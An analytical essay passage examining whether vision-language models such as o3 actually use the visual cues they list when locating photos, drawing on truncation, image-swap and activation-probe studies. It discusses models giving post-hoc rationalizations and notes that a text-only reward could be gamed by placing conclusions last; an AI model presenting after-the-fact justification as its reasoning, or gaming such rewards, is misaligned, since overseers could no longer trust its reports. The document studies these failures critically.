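The *FlagEval Findings Report* also found that extra thinking only marginally improved how well GPT-5, OpenAI's o-series and Gemini 2.5 Flash located photos. Flash listed many more visual clues with thinking on than with it off. The additional clues may have been justification, or real evidence that repeated what Flash already had. The report points out that a developer could train a model that has no thinking stage to produce such lists, so a long list isn't a sign that the model reasoned its way to the answer.

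### Cues first, conclusion last

In the weak explanations that Talreja and colleagues criticized, the conclusion came before the reasons. Their prompt may partly explain this. They asked the model for the country and city and then told it to "also identify" the evidence. A model that had used the cues before writing anything might still answer in that order.

Putting the conclusion last doesn't show that the model reached it last, either. In one GeoRC example from the Philippines, a model gives seven points about features such as a basketball hoop, the vegetation and the utility poles, then concludes that the place is almost certainly in the Philippines. But all seven points already mention the Philippines or Filipinos. The champion's explanation of the same scene compares the road with those of Thailand, Argentina and Uruguay before settling on the Philippines. It reads much more like a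 process of elimination, though a champion who recognized the country at a glance could also have written it.

Talreja and colleagues suggest using rewards during training to discourage post-hoc rationalization. If such a reward depended only on the text, a model could earn it by learning to put its conclusion at the end.

The same difficulty affects a result that Luo and colleagues treat as proof that reasoning models work from clues. They collected usable responses from o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Three people and GPT-4o then marked whether the reasoning for each prediction followed a "clue-based reasoning pattern", in which the model identifies visual features and combines them with its knowledge of the world. The human raters found the pattern in 98 per cent of samples, and the researchers report 97.7 per cent for GPT-4o.

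These figures describe the text, so a model that recognized San Diego from its general look and then listed palm trees, stucco walls and a licence plate would also get a "yes". We would expect a figure near 100 per cent whether the model used the cues to reach its guess or listed them afterwards, so the 98 per cent result can't show which it did.

An experiment on other visual tasks shows that written reasoning can be misleading. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) added misleading hints to maths problems presented as pictures. Models trained to reason mentioned the hints more often than other models did, but their long, fluent traces could still appear to be based on the picture when the answer had followed the hint.

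### Cutting the reasoning short

The main experiment by Sánchez Villegas and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. They had 18 open VLMs answer multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and science, each with an image. They cut off each model's reasoning after every step, made the model answer from what it had written so far, and measured the probability it gave each option.

The models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few. Later steps mostly made them more confident in it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this answer inertia. But on the maths problems, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they used more of their reasoning, so the later steps did improve their answers. On the science questions, most models were already accurate after a few steps and improved little after that.

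They also compared answers given with and without reasoning:

net gain = share of wrong first answers that reasoning corrects − share of right first answers that it overturns

Suppose a model that answers at once names the right country for 60 photos out of 100. After reasoning, it corrects 10 of its 40 mistakes and changes 3 of its 60 correct answers to wrong ones. The net gain is the share of mistakes corrected minus the share of correct answers lost, or 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. If the model had settled on every answer before reasoning, both shares would be zero.

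For the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, the net gain was largest when much of the maths problem was in text and shrank as more of the problem appeared in the picture. InternVL3.5 did not show this pattern. Naming a country from a street scene is probably more like the science questions than the maths problems, because it relies more on recognition and knowledge than on long calculation. This is only a guess, since the researchers did not test photo location.

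o3's run on Willison's photo of El Granada looks like a case of answer inertia. It suggested Cambria before its first crop and guessed Cambria after 25 of them. To find out whether the crops made any difference, someone would have to stop o3 before the first one and make it answer, ideally many times.

### Changing the text or the picture

Reasoning that starts as justification can still affect the final answer. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), the researchers let a model reason about one picture, kept some, all or none of that reasoning, and then swapped the picture. The model responded less to the new picture when more of the earlier reasoning was kept. In one test, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking after the swap fell from 88.8 per cent with none of the reasoning to 34.1 per cent with all of it.

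*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect on confidence. A small Qwen3-VL model reasoned and answered, then did both again with the earlier text still in view. After a single round, the probability it gave to its answer rose almost to 1. On general questions about pictures, confidence also tended to be higher when the reasoning named the predicted answer more often, even when that answer was wrong. A model that writes "Zolotonosha" several times while examining a blurred bus stop might become surer of it in the same way, without making out any more letters.

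However, an answer that follows the text does not by itself show whether the reasoning is honest. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) points out that any coherent reasoner should follow its own text. It is more informative to test whether the picture still affects the answer once the text is there. The researchers did this with questions about where objects are in a picture. They removed the conclusion from each model's reasoning and paired the remaining text with an image that contradicted it. The seven models in their main group mostly followed the text, but three leading closed models still followed the image.

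Closed models such as o3 may therefore rely less on their written reasoning than open models do. If so, results from open models overestimate how much an invented cue in the text would affect o3's guess, and may also overestimate how much that guess depends on the cues o3 describes correctly.

### A location before the first word

Researchers who can see inside a model don't have to rely on its text. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a photo's coordinates could be read from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes the photo. They used a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of those numbers:

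predicted coordinates = activations × fitted weights

They fitted a separate probe for each layer of several models, including CLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average coordinates.

For models trained on both text and images, the probe's R² reached about 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes. In some models, the location information faded in later layers when the model was not asked a question. It lasted much longer when the researchers asked for the latitude and longitude, and R² for landmarks reached 0.88 in Qwen2.5-VL. The probe took its reading before the model had written anything, so at least a rough location was available without written reasoning.

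The location is very rough, though. An R² of 0.88 leaves 12 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.12, or about 35 per cent, of the coordinates' standard deviation. Assuming the photos' longitudes had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be about 24 degrees, or 2,700 km at the equator. That may be accurate enough to identify the continent but not to distinguish Slovenia from Austria. The model may hold a more precise location in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

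The probe also can't show what the location came from. Photos of signs and text gave some indication of location in the vision-language models but not in the models trained on images alone, so the internal location may itself depend on cues. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers. Locatelli and colleagues found that a tenth of Qwen2.5-VL's activations gave 90 per cent of the probe's best performance. One could alter that tenth and see whether the written guess changes. If the guess moves to another continent while the model still describes the same road and poles, the description did not determine the guess.

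### Asking o3 how it estimates latitude

In *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?* (2025), Corin Wagen tried the simpler method of asking. He gave o3 screenshots of photos, without metadata, and was surprised that it could nearly always estimate the latitude to within a few degrees. For three photos it gave 40–45° north, 25–28° north and 34–36° south, and was right each time. He then worked out how this might be possible, with help from conversations with an AI model.

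His answer is shadows. If an object of height H casts a shadow of length S, the sun's elevation is θ = arctan(H/S). At noon in the northern hemisphere, with the sun to the south, the latitude is approximately

latitude = 90° − θ + δ

where δ depends on the date and runs from −23.4° in December to +23.4° in June. At other times of day the formula also needs the hour, which one can estimate from the direction of the shadows and a compass.

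The astronomy is correct, but it can't explain o3's precision unless o3 also has the date. A noon shadow half the height of the object fits a latitude of about 3° north in late December and 50° north in late June. Wagen had this problem when he estimated the latitude of a street scene in Phnom Penh. He got 22° north, plus or minus 23°, while o3 gave 12–15°. The true latitude was 11.5°. When he asked o3 where he had gone wrong, it gave him more astronomy, and he concluded that o3 understood the material better and could do the maths properly.

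o3 may instead have recognized the scene as Cambodian, or at least South-East Asian, and derived the latitude from that. Wagen suggests that o3 can often tell the season from trees and clothing, but in Phnom Penh these are unlikely to reveal the month. He assumed that the latitude narrowed down the place, when the place could just as well have supplied the latitude.

Asking a model how it located a photo can't settle this, because the question prompts it to give a method that would work, and its training data contain plenty of astronomy. Goedecke's failure to get better guesses from o3's own advice is another reason for doubt. A better check would be to give o3 a photo of a post and its shadow on bare ground, with a compass direction but no other clue to the place or season. If o3 could give the latitude to within a few degrees, it would need some source of information that Wagen's formula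 doesn't include. If it couldn't, it must have relied heavily on the rest of the scene in Wagen's photos.

### What outsiders can't test

To cut a trace short, researchers need the full trace and a way to make the model answer from part of it. To probe the model, they need its activations. OpenAI doesn't provide the access needed for either test on o3, so most of the direct evidence comes from open models. Outsiders can lower the effort setting or ask for an immediate answer, but they can't confirm that the model did no hidden reasoning first.

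A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text, because it may omit or move the step where a place name first appeared. The FlagEval evaluators had only summaries from most models, so they left open whether behaviours such as self-reflection and backtracking are necessary.

Changing a cue in a model's visible reasoning and pasting it into a new message may not have the same effect as changing the cue while the model is writing. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, accuracy that had fallen to 34.1 per cent recovered to 85.4 per cent when the researchers questioned the model in a further turn of the conversation, with all the earlier reasoning still present. If o3 behaves similarly, it might ignore an altered cue in a pasted message that would have changed its guess inside the original trace. OpenAI could run the proper test by cutting o3's traces at each step and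 recording when the final place first becomes the most likely answer.
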